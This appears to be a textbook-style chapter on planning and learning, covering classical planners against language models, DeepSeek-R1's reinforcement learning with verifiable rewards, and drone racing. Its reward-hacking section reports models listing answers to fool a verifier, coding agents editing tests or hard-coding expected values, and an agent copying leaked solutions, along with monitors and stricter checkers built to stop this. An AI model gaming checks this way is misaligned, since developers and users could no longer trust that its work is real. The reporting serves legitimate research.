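The goal alone does not determine what counts as success. In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, even one in which the truck loads the parcel, unloads it and loads it again before making the trip. Satisficing competitions, however, usually give more credit for lower-cost plans. In agile planning, only the time taken to find a plan matters. In cost-optimal planning, the planner must return a plan with the lowest possible cost, so it must also rule out any plan with a lower cost.

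Requiring the shortest plan can make a task much harder. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Finding a plan is easy, because the arm can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues point out, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. If the owner only asks for the blocks to be rearranged, the designer doesn't know whether any plan will do or whether it must be the shortest.

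Sometimes no plan can achieve every goal, or achieving them all costs more than it is worth. The designer can then write soft goals, each with a value, and ask for the plan with the highest total value minus cost. Suppose delivery is worth 12 and having the truck in Paris at the end is worth 3. Each drive costs 4, and loading and unloading cost 1 each. Doing nothing scores 3, because the truck is already in Paris. Delivering and returning to Paris scores 15 − 10 = 5. Delivering and leaving the truck in London scores 12 − 6 = 6, so that is the best plan. If having the truck in Paris at the end were worth more than 4, the best plan would include the drive back.

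A designer can also fix a budget and ask the planner for the most valuable set of goals it can achieve within that budget. With a budget of 6, the truck can deliver the parcel but can't return, whatever the return is worth.

Katz and colleagues note that planners can convert soft goals into an ordinary planning task, for example by adding an action that gives up a goal at a cost equal to its value. Delivering without returning then costs 6 + 3 = 9, delivering and returning costs 10, and giving up on delivery costs 12. The lowest-cost plan in the converted task is the best plan in the original, so a planner that handles only hard goals and costs can find it. The designer still has to choose the values, much as the designer of a reward has to choose a penalty for each move.

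### What the goal leaves out

A goal specifies a few facts about the final state and leaves the rest open. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a similar truck example in which the goal is only to get the package to London. The three-step plan meets that goal and leaves the truck in London. If the haulier needed the truck back, the designer, not the planner, made the mistake by leaving that requirement out of the performance measure.

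Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a hospital domain in which moving or discharging a patient leaves a dirty bed. The planner has to deal with the dirt if a later step in the same plan needs that bed, but a plan that leaves the bed dirty for tomorrow's patient is still valid. A planner therefore takes side effects into account only when they affect its route to the goal or the plan's cost. Minimising cost gives some protection, because a plan with no wasted steps tends to disturb less, but it also means leaving the bed dirty if cleaning is an extra action.

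A goal on the final state also leaves out how the agent gets there. A plan can send the parcel to London through a city where it may not legally travel and still satisfy the goal. The 2006 version of PDDL added trajectory constraints, which apply to the whole sequence of states. They can require a condition to hold always, at some time, at most once, or before another condition. The designer can also mark them as preferences, which a plan may violate but with a penalty.

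A designer can often turn such a constraint into an ordinary goal by adding a fact that records whether it has been met. To require a stop at customs, the designer includes the fact "customs visited" in the goal and makes it true once the agent arrives at customs. Some conditions have no final state in which to check a goal, such as Geffner's example of visiting rooms 5 and 7 forever. No finite plan can satisfy that condition, so the solution has to be a rule for acting that repeats.

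Constraints can only refer to facts in the model. If the model has no fact for noise, the designer can't forbid a noisy route, and the planner can't distinguish it from a quiet one. Adding the missing fact means finding out which actions cause noise, which may take more work than writing the constraint.

### New goals without retraining

Planners need this modelling work but can reuse it for other goals. If the parcel has to go to Lyon instead, the planner derives a new relaxed task and new estimates automatically. This is Geffner's main argument for solvers over learners, which need experience of related problems.

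DQN, a reinforcement learner, and IW(1), a planner, play Atari video games about equally well. DQN needs a great deal of training but then chooses its moves almost instantly. IW(1) needs no training but takes around half a second to choose each move. It tries out moves in the game's emulator and keeps only those states in which some feature of the game takes a value that has not appeared earlier in the search. This keeps the search small, even though the game has an enormous number of states.

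Geffner himself replies that solvers need models and somebody has to supply them. IW(1) needs no written list of preconditions and effects, but it needs an emulator in which to try its moves, and no such emulator exists for most of the world. Engineers wrote the models for *Shakey*-style robots, but a household robot would have to cope with whatever its owner asks for.

*EvoPlan* (2026) includes tests on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals used predicates in the supplied model. It solved none of the other 75, which involved heating, cooling or cleaning something, because the model had no matching predicates. EvoPlan's own planner, which uses a language model to bridge such gaps, solved 98.5% of the tasks.

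Language models can also write the PDDL. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that turns a written description into a PDDL task and passes it to a planner. It succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% when a language model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. This greatly weakens the objection that planning models take too much work to write. The model can still be wrong, though, and a validator that uses the same mistaken description will accept the planner's plan even if it fails in the world.

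Geffner's contrast also overstates the limits of learners. He argued in 2018 that neural networks with fixed-size inputs could not handle planning problems of arbitrary size. Gehring and colleagues later used a network that accepts any number of objects and takes the goal as part of its input. After training on many problems from one domain, it can evaluate states for a new goal in that domain without retraining. It must still be retrained for a new domain, whereas a planner needs only a new domain file.

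### A planning heuristic as a reward

Gehring and colleagues use potential-based shaping to turn a planning heuristic into a reward for training their network. In the truck example, ignoring discounting, each action earns a reward of −1 plus the drop in the relaxed estimate. Loading lowers the estimate from 3 to 2, so its reward is 0. Driving to London leaves the estimate at 2, so its reward is −1. Unloading and driving home each lower the estimate by 1, so each earns 0.

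The shaped rewards add up to −1, the difference between the relaxed estimate of 3 and the true cost of 4. The learner therefore has to learn only the part of the delivery's cost that the heuristic missed, in this case the extra drive that the relaxation ignored.

The learned values then replace the heuristic in a greedy best-first search. Gehring and colleagues trained each version 20 times and limited the search to 100,000 evaluated states per problem. They used FF and the additive heuristic, which estimates the relaxed cost of each goal fact separately and adds the results.

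| Domain and heuristic | Problems | Solved with the heuristic alone | Solved after learning (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, additive | 250 | 126 | 186.6 |
| Blocks, FF | 250 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry, additive | 250 | 138 | 233.9 |
| Logistics, additive | 250 | 106 | 54.1 |
| Logistics, FF | 250 | 243 | 79.8 |

Learning helped considerably with blocks and ferries, but in logistics it made a good heuristic much worse. This is consistent with the theorem that shaping preserves the best policies, because the theorem concerns exact optimal values, and a network with limited training may be far from them. Luck also mattered. The best of the 20 FF runs in logistics solved 189 problems, more than twice the average. Shaping still made the goal easier to find during training. In blocks, the learner reached it 621 times on average with FF and 362 times without a heuristic.

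A bad learned heuristic can make the search fail to find a plan within its limit, but it can't make the planner return an invalid one. The planner still uses the model to check which actions are possible and the goal to decide when to stop.

### Language models against planners

Unlike a classical planner, a language model that writes out a plan directly may include an impossible action or stop short of the goal, so someone has to check the result. Until recently, most of these plans failed. But in a 2025 study revised in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues found that the best models now match or beat leading planners at finding valid plans.

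The study used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that no model could have seen them in training. Tasks in the blocks domain had up to 477 blocks, and LAMA's plans for that domain ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its answer. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

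| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini's lead over them depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

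Scrambling replaces every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks in total. Its reasoning often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so it may have drawn on training data about them. But it solved seven fewer tasks across those four domains and also seven fewer across the four it never identified, so recognition can't explain most of its success. This also counts against Geffner's view that only solvers can take on an unfamiliar domain from its description.

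Planners still need much less computing power than language models. They ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini sometimes used all 65,536 of its allowed reasoning tokens on a single scrambled task.

The comparison also tests only whether a system finds a valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the stacks, which is valid but can take far more steps than the shortest plan. Language models do not guarantee optimal plans, and Corrêa and colleagues conclude that classical planners remain decisively better where the shortest plan is required. A language model's failure to find a plan also does not show that none exists. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on unsolvable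 tasks, the models recognised them as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. Those were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, much weaker than the ones that now rival planners, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

A validator can catch invalid plans, and a user can ask the model to try again. Katz and colleagues warn that this works only if the model produces valid plans reasonably often. On long tasks with strict preconditions, valid plans can be so rare that finding one takes an impractical number of attempts.

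In much of the newer work, language models write planning programs instead of plans. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift. The model does its heavy computation once per domain, and the resulting program solves the individual tasks on an ordinary computer. On a public leaderboard of heuristics written by language models, those written by GPT-5 solve 450 of 720 tasks, compared with 396 for LAMA and 448 for Fast Downward Stone Soup, a strong combination of planners from 2023.

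The relaxed estimate left hill climbing stuck once the truck was loaded. Pereira and colleagues ask Gemini 3.1 Pro for heuristics that never do this. A program tests each candidate on small tasks, and when it finds a state from which no action lowers the estimate, it sends that state to Gemini as a counterexample. One early Blocksworld heuristic failed when two blocks each stood in the other's way, because it counted the extra work only after the arm had picked one of them up. Gemini's revised version detected the conflict before the arm picked up either block.

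The process needed 3.4 candidates per domain on average. The resulting heuristics solved about 623 of the 900 tasks by hill climbing alone, more than twice as many as FF solved with a full search. In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, and the other failures came from the five-minute time limit. Plan quality can also come close to a conventional planner's. In *GenePlan* (2026), planning programs evolved with a language model scored 0.91 on plan cost, where 1 is best, against 0.93 for Fast Downward with 30 minutes per task.

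The newest models have extended this approach to robots, which need collision-free movements as well as a sequence of actions. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) had coding agents write programs for such tasks. In the 16 environments with a hand-engineered planner for comparison, that planner succeeded 47% of the time. OpenAI's Codex agent reached 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 95% with GPT-6 Astra.

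## A language model trained by reward from an automatic checker

A validator such as VAL checks a plan after a language model has written it, but a developer can also use such a check during training. The developer sets a problem, has the model write several answers, runs a program that marks them, and adjusts the model so that answers like the ones that passed become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*.

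DeepSeek trained two language models from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. The first, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards that programs computed. The second, R1, also learned from example answers and from rewards that other neural networks computed, which made it more useful for everyday requests.

### Text as the state, tokens as the actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. There is no need to learn how actions change the state, because each new token is added to the end of the text.

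The hard part is choosing the tokens. By the end of R1-Zero's training, its answers could be up to 65,536 tokens long, and the reward came only after the last token. This is as sparse as rewarding the delivery robot only when it reaches the door. The reward was also undiscounted, so a correct answer received the same reward after 30,000 tokens as after 300.

### Rewards from rules

Guo and colleagues used a template to instruct R1-Zero to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They added two rewards with equal weight. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was correct. For maths problems, the model had to put its result in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code on test cases. The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was between its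 markers.

DeepSeek wanted a language model that reasons well, but neither rule checks the reasoning. A faulty argument that ends in the right number earns the full reward, while a good argument with a mistake in the last line earns only the format reward. Guo and colleagues deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model could discover.

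DeepSeek chose not to train R1-Zero with a learned reward model, a second neural network trained to score answers. Its researchers had seen such models lead to reward hacking during long training, where the policy gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Retraining the reward model to fix this would also have taken more computing power and complicated the work.

No rule can mark a poem or a piece of advice, so Guo and colleagues had to train reward models for R1. They trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to judge helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled answers to judge safety. A graph in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* shows the score from the helpfulness model rising over several hundred training steps while success on competitive programming problems falls. They therefore used these preference rewards only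 in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

### From scores to probabilities

R1-Zero learned by a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, directly, whereas other kinds of reinforcement learning first estimate the value of each state or action. Ronald Williams published an early policy gradient method for neural networks in 1992.

Let π(o | q) be the probability that the language model gives answer o to question q, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The expected reward is the sum of π(o | q) r(o) over all possible answers. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ raises it fastest, is

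∇ E[ r(o) ] = E[ r(o) ∇ log π(o | q) ].

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the language model writes, so a trainer can estimate it from a sample of answers and make each one more probable in proportion to its reward. The formula uses the value of r but not its slope, so a compiler that only passes or fails a program can supply the reward.

Subtracting a fixed number b from every reward leaves the average direction unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ log π(o | q) is 0. If b is close to the expected reward, the subtraction makes the estimate much less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, estimates b with a value function, usually a second network about as large as the language model. Guo and colleagues point out that the final reward is hard for such a network to predict from a half-finished answer,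 because a language model may write a page of reasoning and then reject it.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the value network with a group of answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The trainer scored them and gave each one an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

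In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
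| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all the rewards are equal, each reward minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so to avoid dividing by 0, programs add a tiny constant to it, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes in its definition. Every advantage is then 0, and the language model learns nothing about the question from the group.

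This happens when questions are too easy or too hard. If the model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, about 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek-V3 Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, which Guo and colleagues credit for its ability to produce plausible solutions for the later training to select from.

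Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a mistake and a later correction, the update makes both more likely. Patterns that lead to correct results become more common relative to others only over many answers.

### Clipping and the reference model

The trainer next raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. R1-Zero's trainer drew 8,192 answers at a time and used them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy was no longer the one that had written the answers. GRPO limits how far old answers can move it. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The trainer maximises the average over the group of

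min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − βD,

where "clip" replaces ρ with the nearest number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2. For the correct answer in the example, the first part rises until the answer is 1.2 times as probable as before and then stays at 2.08, so raising the probability further gains nothing. For a wrong answer, the push stops once the probability has dropped to 0.8 times its old value.

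In the first stage of training R1, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10. This allows an answer to become up to eleven times as probable and puts no limit on decreases, because 1 − ε is negative and ρ cannot be. They report that lower values can cut off the learning signal for many tokens, while higher values can make training unstable.

The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the policy. If x is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability, then D = x − log x − 1, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. R1-Zero's penalty was weak. With β at 0.001, doubling an answer's probability relative to the reference model gives a penalty of about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for the correct answer in the example. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model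 with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit how far the policy could move over the whole of training.

GRPO's main benefit over PPO is that it uses fewer computing resources. Guo and colleagues compared the two on maths problems and found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting. After careful tuning, PPO did nearly as well, but it still needed the extra network.

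### What R1-Zero learned

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition whose problems have numerical answers. During 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the evaluators sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one. Training took about 198 hours on 512 processors, and Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

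R1-Zero's answers also became much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. No rule rewarded length or self-correction, but answers with more working and checking were presumably correct more often, so training reinforced them.

R1-Zero was weakest in things the rules did not score. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller language model, this reward slightly lowered programming performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers. Readability had been part of the performance measure from the start, and this reward made it part of the objective.

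| Benchmark | Ability tested | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | 24.7 | 87.6 |

These were frontier results in early 2025, but newer systems have surpassed them. In the planning study described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other developers adopted the general method, now usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo and colleagues had used it little for software engineering because running the tests took too long. By November 2026, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), developers were using it to train frontier coding agents, with real software projects as the tasks and a passing test suite as the reward.

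### No reward after training

The checker is used only during training. When the deployed language model receives a question, it repeatedly computes probabilities for the next token and draws one, without using a reward. R1-Zero has no value function left over from training either, because GRPO doesn't train one.

A user can still run tests on the finished answer and ask for another, but then the user's program checks it. One way to use more computation at run time is to generate many answers and take the most common one, which involves no reward either.

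Correcting a mistake in the reward means retraining the model, as with other trained policies. Instructions can still change what the model does, because they are part of the text and so part of the state.

### Answers that pass without solving the problem

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains, said which ones were heading east, and asked for a rule that explained why. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tests whether the answer correctly sorts the same trains, so a bare list of the eastbound ones also passes, although it isn't a rule and would be useless for a new train. To catch such lists, they renamed all the trains and checked the same answer again, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a rule about red cars.

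On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368 and the full GPT-5 gave 4. The eight language models that, as far as is known, were not trained with verifiable rewards gave none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to this kind of training, but two versions of the open model Olmo 3 in their table also had such training and gave no lists. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in full, so the comparison between companies is only suggestive.

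Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a small Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the checker that renames the trains. With the ordinary checker, the model's ordinary score and its score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

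Coding agents can take shortcuts too. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9% of the short programming problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected value.

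Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and report any flawed test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time when given the same instructions to stop and report. On the larger software tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem back to a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

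The rate also varies widely between sets of tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set, though METR notes that those tasks may also have been harder.

These two studies tested finished systems, so they can't show how the agents acquired the behaviour. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) observed it during training. They trained a coding agent to fix faults in real software and rewarded it when the test suite passed. They had deleted later versions of the software from the project history and cut off the network where the task didn't need it, but the agent still sometimes found a copy of the existing solution. Attempts in which it did so passed 72% of the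 time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward favoured them.

The team then added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for steps in which the model looks up the answer. AI agents acting as reviewers kept adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives the averages over three benchmarks.

| Share of attempts | Trained on tests alone | Trained with the monitor |
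|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total number of passes alone would suggest that the monitor made the agent worse. The improvement in the first row may be somewhat overstated, however, because the monitor that shaped the training also classified passes as clean, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest solution.

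### The case for better checkers

Reward hacking exploits a fault in the checker, so one obvious remedy is to fix the checker. Helff and colleagues' experiment supports this, since the stricter checker eliminated the problem. Designers of new benchmarks also try to make their checkers harder to exploit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) keeps the expected results where the agent's code can't read them, creates some of its test inputs only at grading time, and describes how its designers attacked their own checkers before release.

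Some evidence also suggests that a faulty checker may do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 short programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per task. Wrong programs often earned a reward under the original tests. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and about 48% of these contained real errors. Yet on new tasks, the version trained with the extra tests was only 0.20 percentage points ahead, well within the margin of error.

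Zhang's result and Helff and colleagues' result need not conflict, because the loopholes were different. Listing the trains works on every train task, so a language model that discovers this trick can reuse it. Each weak programming test let through particular wrong programs for a particular task, so there was no general trick to learn, and the untrained language models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang also trained language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for only 400 steps, and makes no claim about larger models.

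The evidence against relying on better checkers comes mostly from larger systems. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so a checker that works against one language model may fail against its successor.

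Repairing the tests is harder than finding the faults. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model rejected the correct solution, and so would have penalized correct work. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches this error. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in one agent's training data. The check requires a correct solution, which a developer may not have for a problem nobody has solved.

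A test suite also checks only the finished code, not how the agent obtained it. The Qwen Team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, and that developers must keep revising the checker during training. Their monitor is a better checker in a broad sense, but it worked because people and programs kept updating it.

Fixing the checker doesn't remove habits that a language model already has. Gui tested frontier models on coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly all the models still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that did leak answers. That explanation fits the evidence, but the study did not train any models to test it. The behaviour may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report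 that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Tasks with no automatic checker

Most of what people ask of a language model has no known answer or test suite. Researchers increasingly score such tasks with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for one request. A second language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the combined weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

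Suppose someone asks for a letter of complaint. Asking for a refund has a weight of 3, giving the date of purchase has a weight of 2, and insulting the shop is an undesirable criterion with a weight of 1. A polite letter that asks for a refund but omits the date scores (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 0.67. If the letter also insulted the shop, it would score 0.5. GRPO can use these scores just as it uses 1 and 0. Partial scores also make it less likely that every response in a group gets the same score, which would give GRPO no training signal.

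The person who writes the rubric has to decide that a refund matters three times as much as politeness, and the judge can still be wrong. One way to limit the judge's influence is to have a program check some of the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check, such as whether the answer gives a particular time, from those that require an understanding of language. Rubrics can also improve rewards for problems that have a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument even when the final answer is right, which R1-Zero's rules could not do.

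The measured gains so far vary. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 in a small experiment on following complicated instructions. The experimenters used the same 81 requests to pick the best of ten versions and to measure the gain, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

The Qwen Team tried rubrics on web pages, where code can run without errors but produce a page that looks bad or responds wrongly to a click. When the judge saw only the code and screenshots, the language model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. The team then had a program open each page in a browser, click and type, and pass a recording to the judge. Code length stayed stable, and the pages scored better on new tasks.

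They also took rewards from users, whose own measure of success the other methods try to approximate. They collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply from the engineer as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20% of the replies were rejections and only 3.5% were approvals, because satisfied people usually go on to the next task. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The labels still depend on the language model's interpretation of each reply, and an engineer can approve code whose faults appear only later.

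## A racing drone steered by optimal control and by reinforcement learning

A drone race has a simpler performance measure than a coding assistant's work, which an engineer can misjudge. The drone must pass every gate in the right order, and the lowest time wins. But the drone can't easily use lap time to choose its commands, because a lap lasts about five seconds and it has only a few milliseconds to pick each command in flight. Designers therefore give it an objective that is easier to compute.

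Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three such substitutes, two from optimal control and one from reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether any difference came from the substitute or from the algorithm that optimised it. They used one type of quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) and one track with seven gates. The track's hardest part is a "split-S", in which the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through another directly below it. Cameras around the hall measured the drone's position.

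### Three substitutes for lap time

The racing problem is to find the commands that minimise total time, given a model of the drone's physics, its maximum thrust and the order of the gates. Solving it takes hours and produces a time-optimal trajectory, which specifies the drone's position, speed and tilt at every instant. Replaying the computed commands would work only if the model were perfect. Real air and batteries differ from the model, so errors would build up until the drone crashed.

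Trajectory tracking computes this trajectory before the race and then uses model predictive control to stay close to it. At each moment the controller looks N steps ahead and minimises the sum of

‖sₖ − sₖʳᵉᶠ‖_Q + ‖aₖ − aₖʳᵉᶠ‖_R,

where sₖ and aₖ are the predicted state and command at step k, and "ref" marks the planned ones. The bars stand for a sum of squares weighted by Q or R. Lap time does not appear in this cost. The drone flies fast only because its reference does.

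Contouring control also follows a path, but it doesn't fix when the drone must reach each point. Its cost is the sum of ‖eₖ‖_Q + ‖ωₖ‖_R over the same steps, minus ρθ_N. Here eₖ is the drone's distance from the path, ωₖ is how fast it is rotating, and θ_N is how far along the path it will be at the end of the horizon. A larger ρ makes the drone faster but less accurate. The path can be computed in far less time by using a crude model that treats the drone as a single point.

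The learned policy has no reference at all. At each step its reward is

r = ‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖,

where g is the centre of the next gate and pₖ is the drone's position, so the reward is the distance gained towards the gate minus a small charge for rotating. A collision costs 10 and finishing earns 10. Song and colleagues call this gate progress. They preferred it to lap time, which would be a sparse reward. Unlike the simple bonus for getting closer in the parcel task, gate progress takes back what it gave if the drone moves away again.

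Gate progress also differs from lap time, because the distance gained between two gates adds up to the same total at any speed. A faster drone scores more because discounting favours early progress and because it gets further before a training run reaches its maximum length. The reward also draws the drone towards the centre of each gate, although a race allows it to pass anywhere inside the frame.

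The policy is a small neural network. It receives the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the next two gates, and it outputs a total thrust and three rotation rates. A conventional low-level controller turns these into motor commands. Training takes minutes in a simulator on an ordinary workstation.

### Lap times and crashes

Song and colleagues designed all three systems with the same nominal model, which treats the drone as a simple rigid body. They tested each in simulation from 50 random starting positions, with a 40-millisecond delay and random variation in thrust and drag. They repeated the test in a more realistic simulator with detailed propeller aerodynamics, and then flew a real drone.

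| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking was the fastest method when it worked, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. A time-optimal trajectory always uses all the available thrust, so it leaves none for corrections. At 20 metres per second, a drone that is a tenth of a second late is 2 metres behind its reference, and it can't accelerate any harder to catch up.

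Both controllers can fly the track reliably if they fly more slowly. In earlier work, tracking a trajectory planned with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to tracking at the drone's limit.

Whether 5.35 seconds with 85% success is better than 6.12 seconds with 100% depends on how much a crash matters, much as the parcel's best route depended on the value of an unbroken parcel. A few crashes do little harm in a time trial where only the best lap counts, but a single crash can lose a head-to-head race. On a more powerful drone, the learned policy flew 15 laps without a crash, so it was not always this unreliable.

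### Separating the objective from the optimiser

Reinforcement learning might have done better than optimal control because it optimises more effectively or because it was given a better objective. Song and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

Reinforcement learning had no advantage over the predictive controller when both used the same tracking cost. To test the optimiser, the researchers trained a policy on this cost, with the same weights as the controller, until it stopped improving. The policy followed the reference less accurately than the controller on both the nominal and the realistic model. Both flew the nominal track in about 4.9 seconds and failed on the realistic model.

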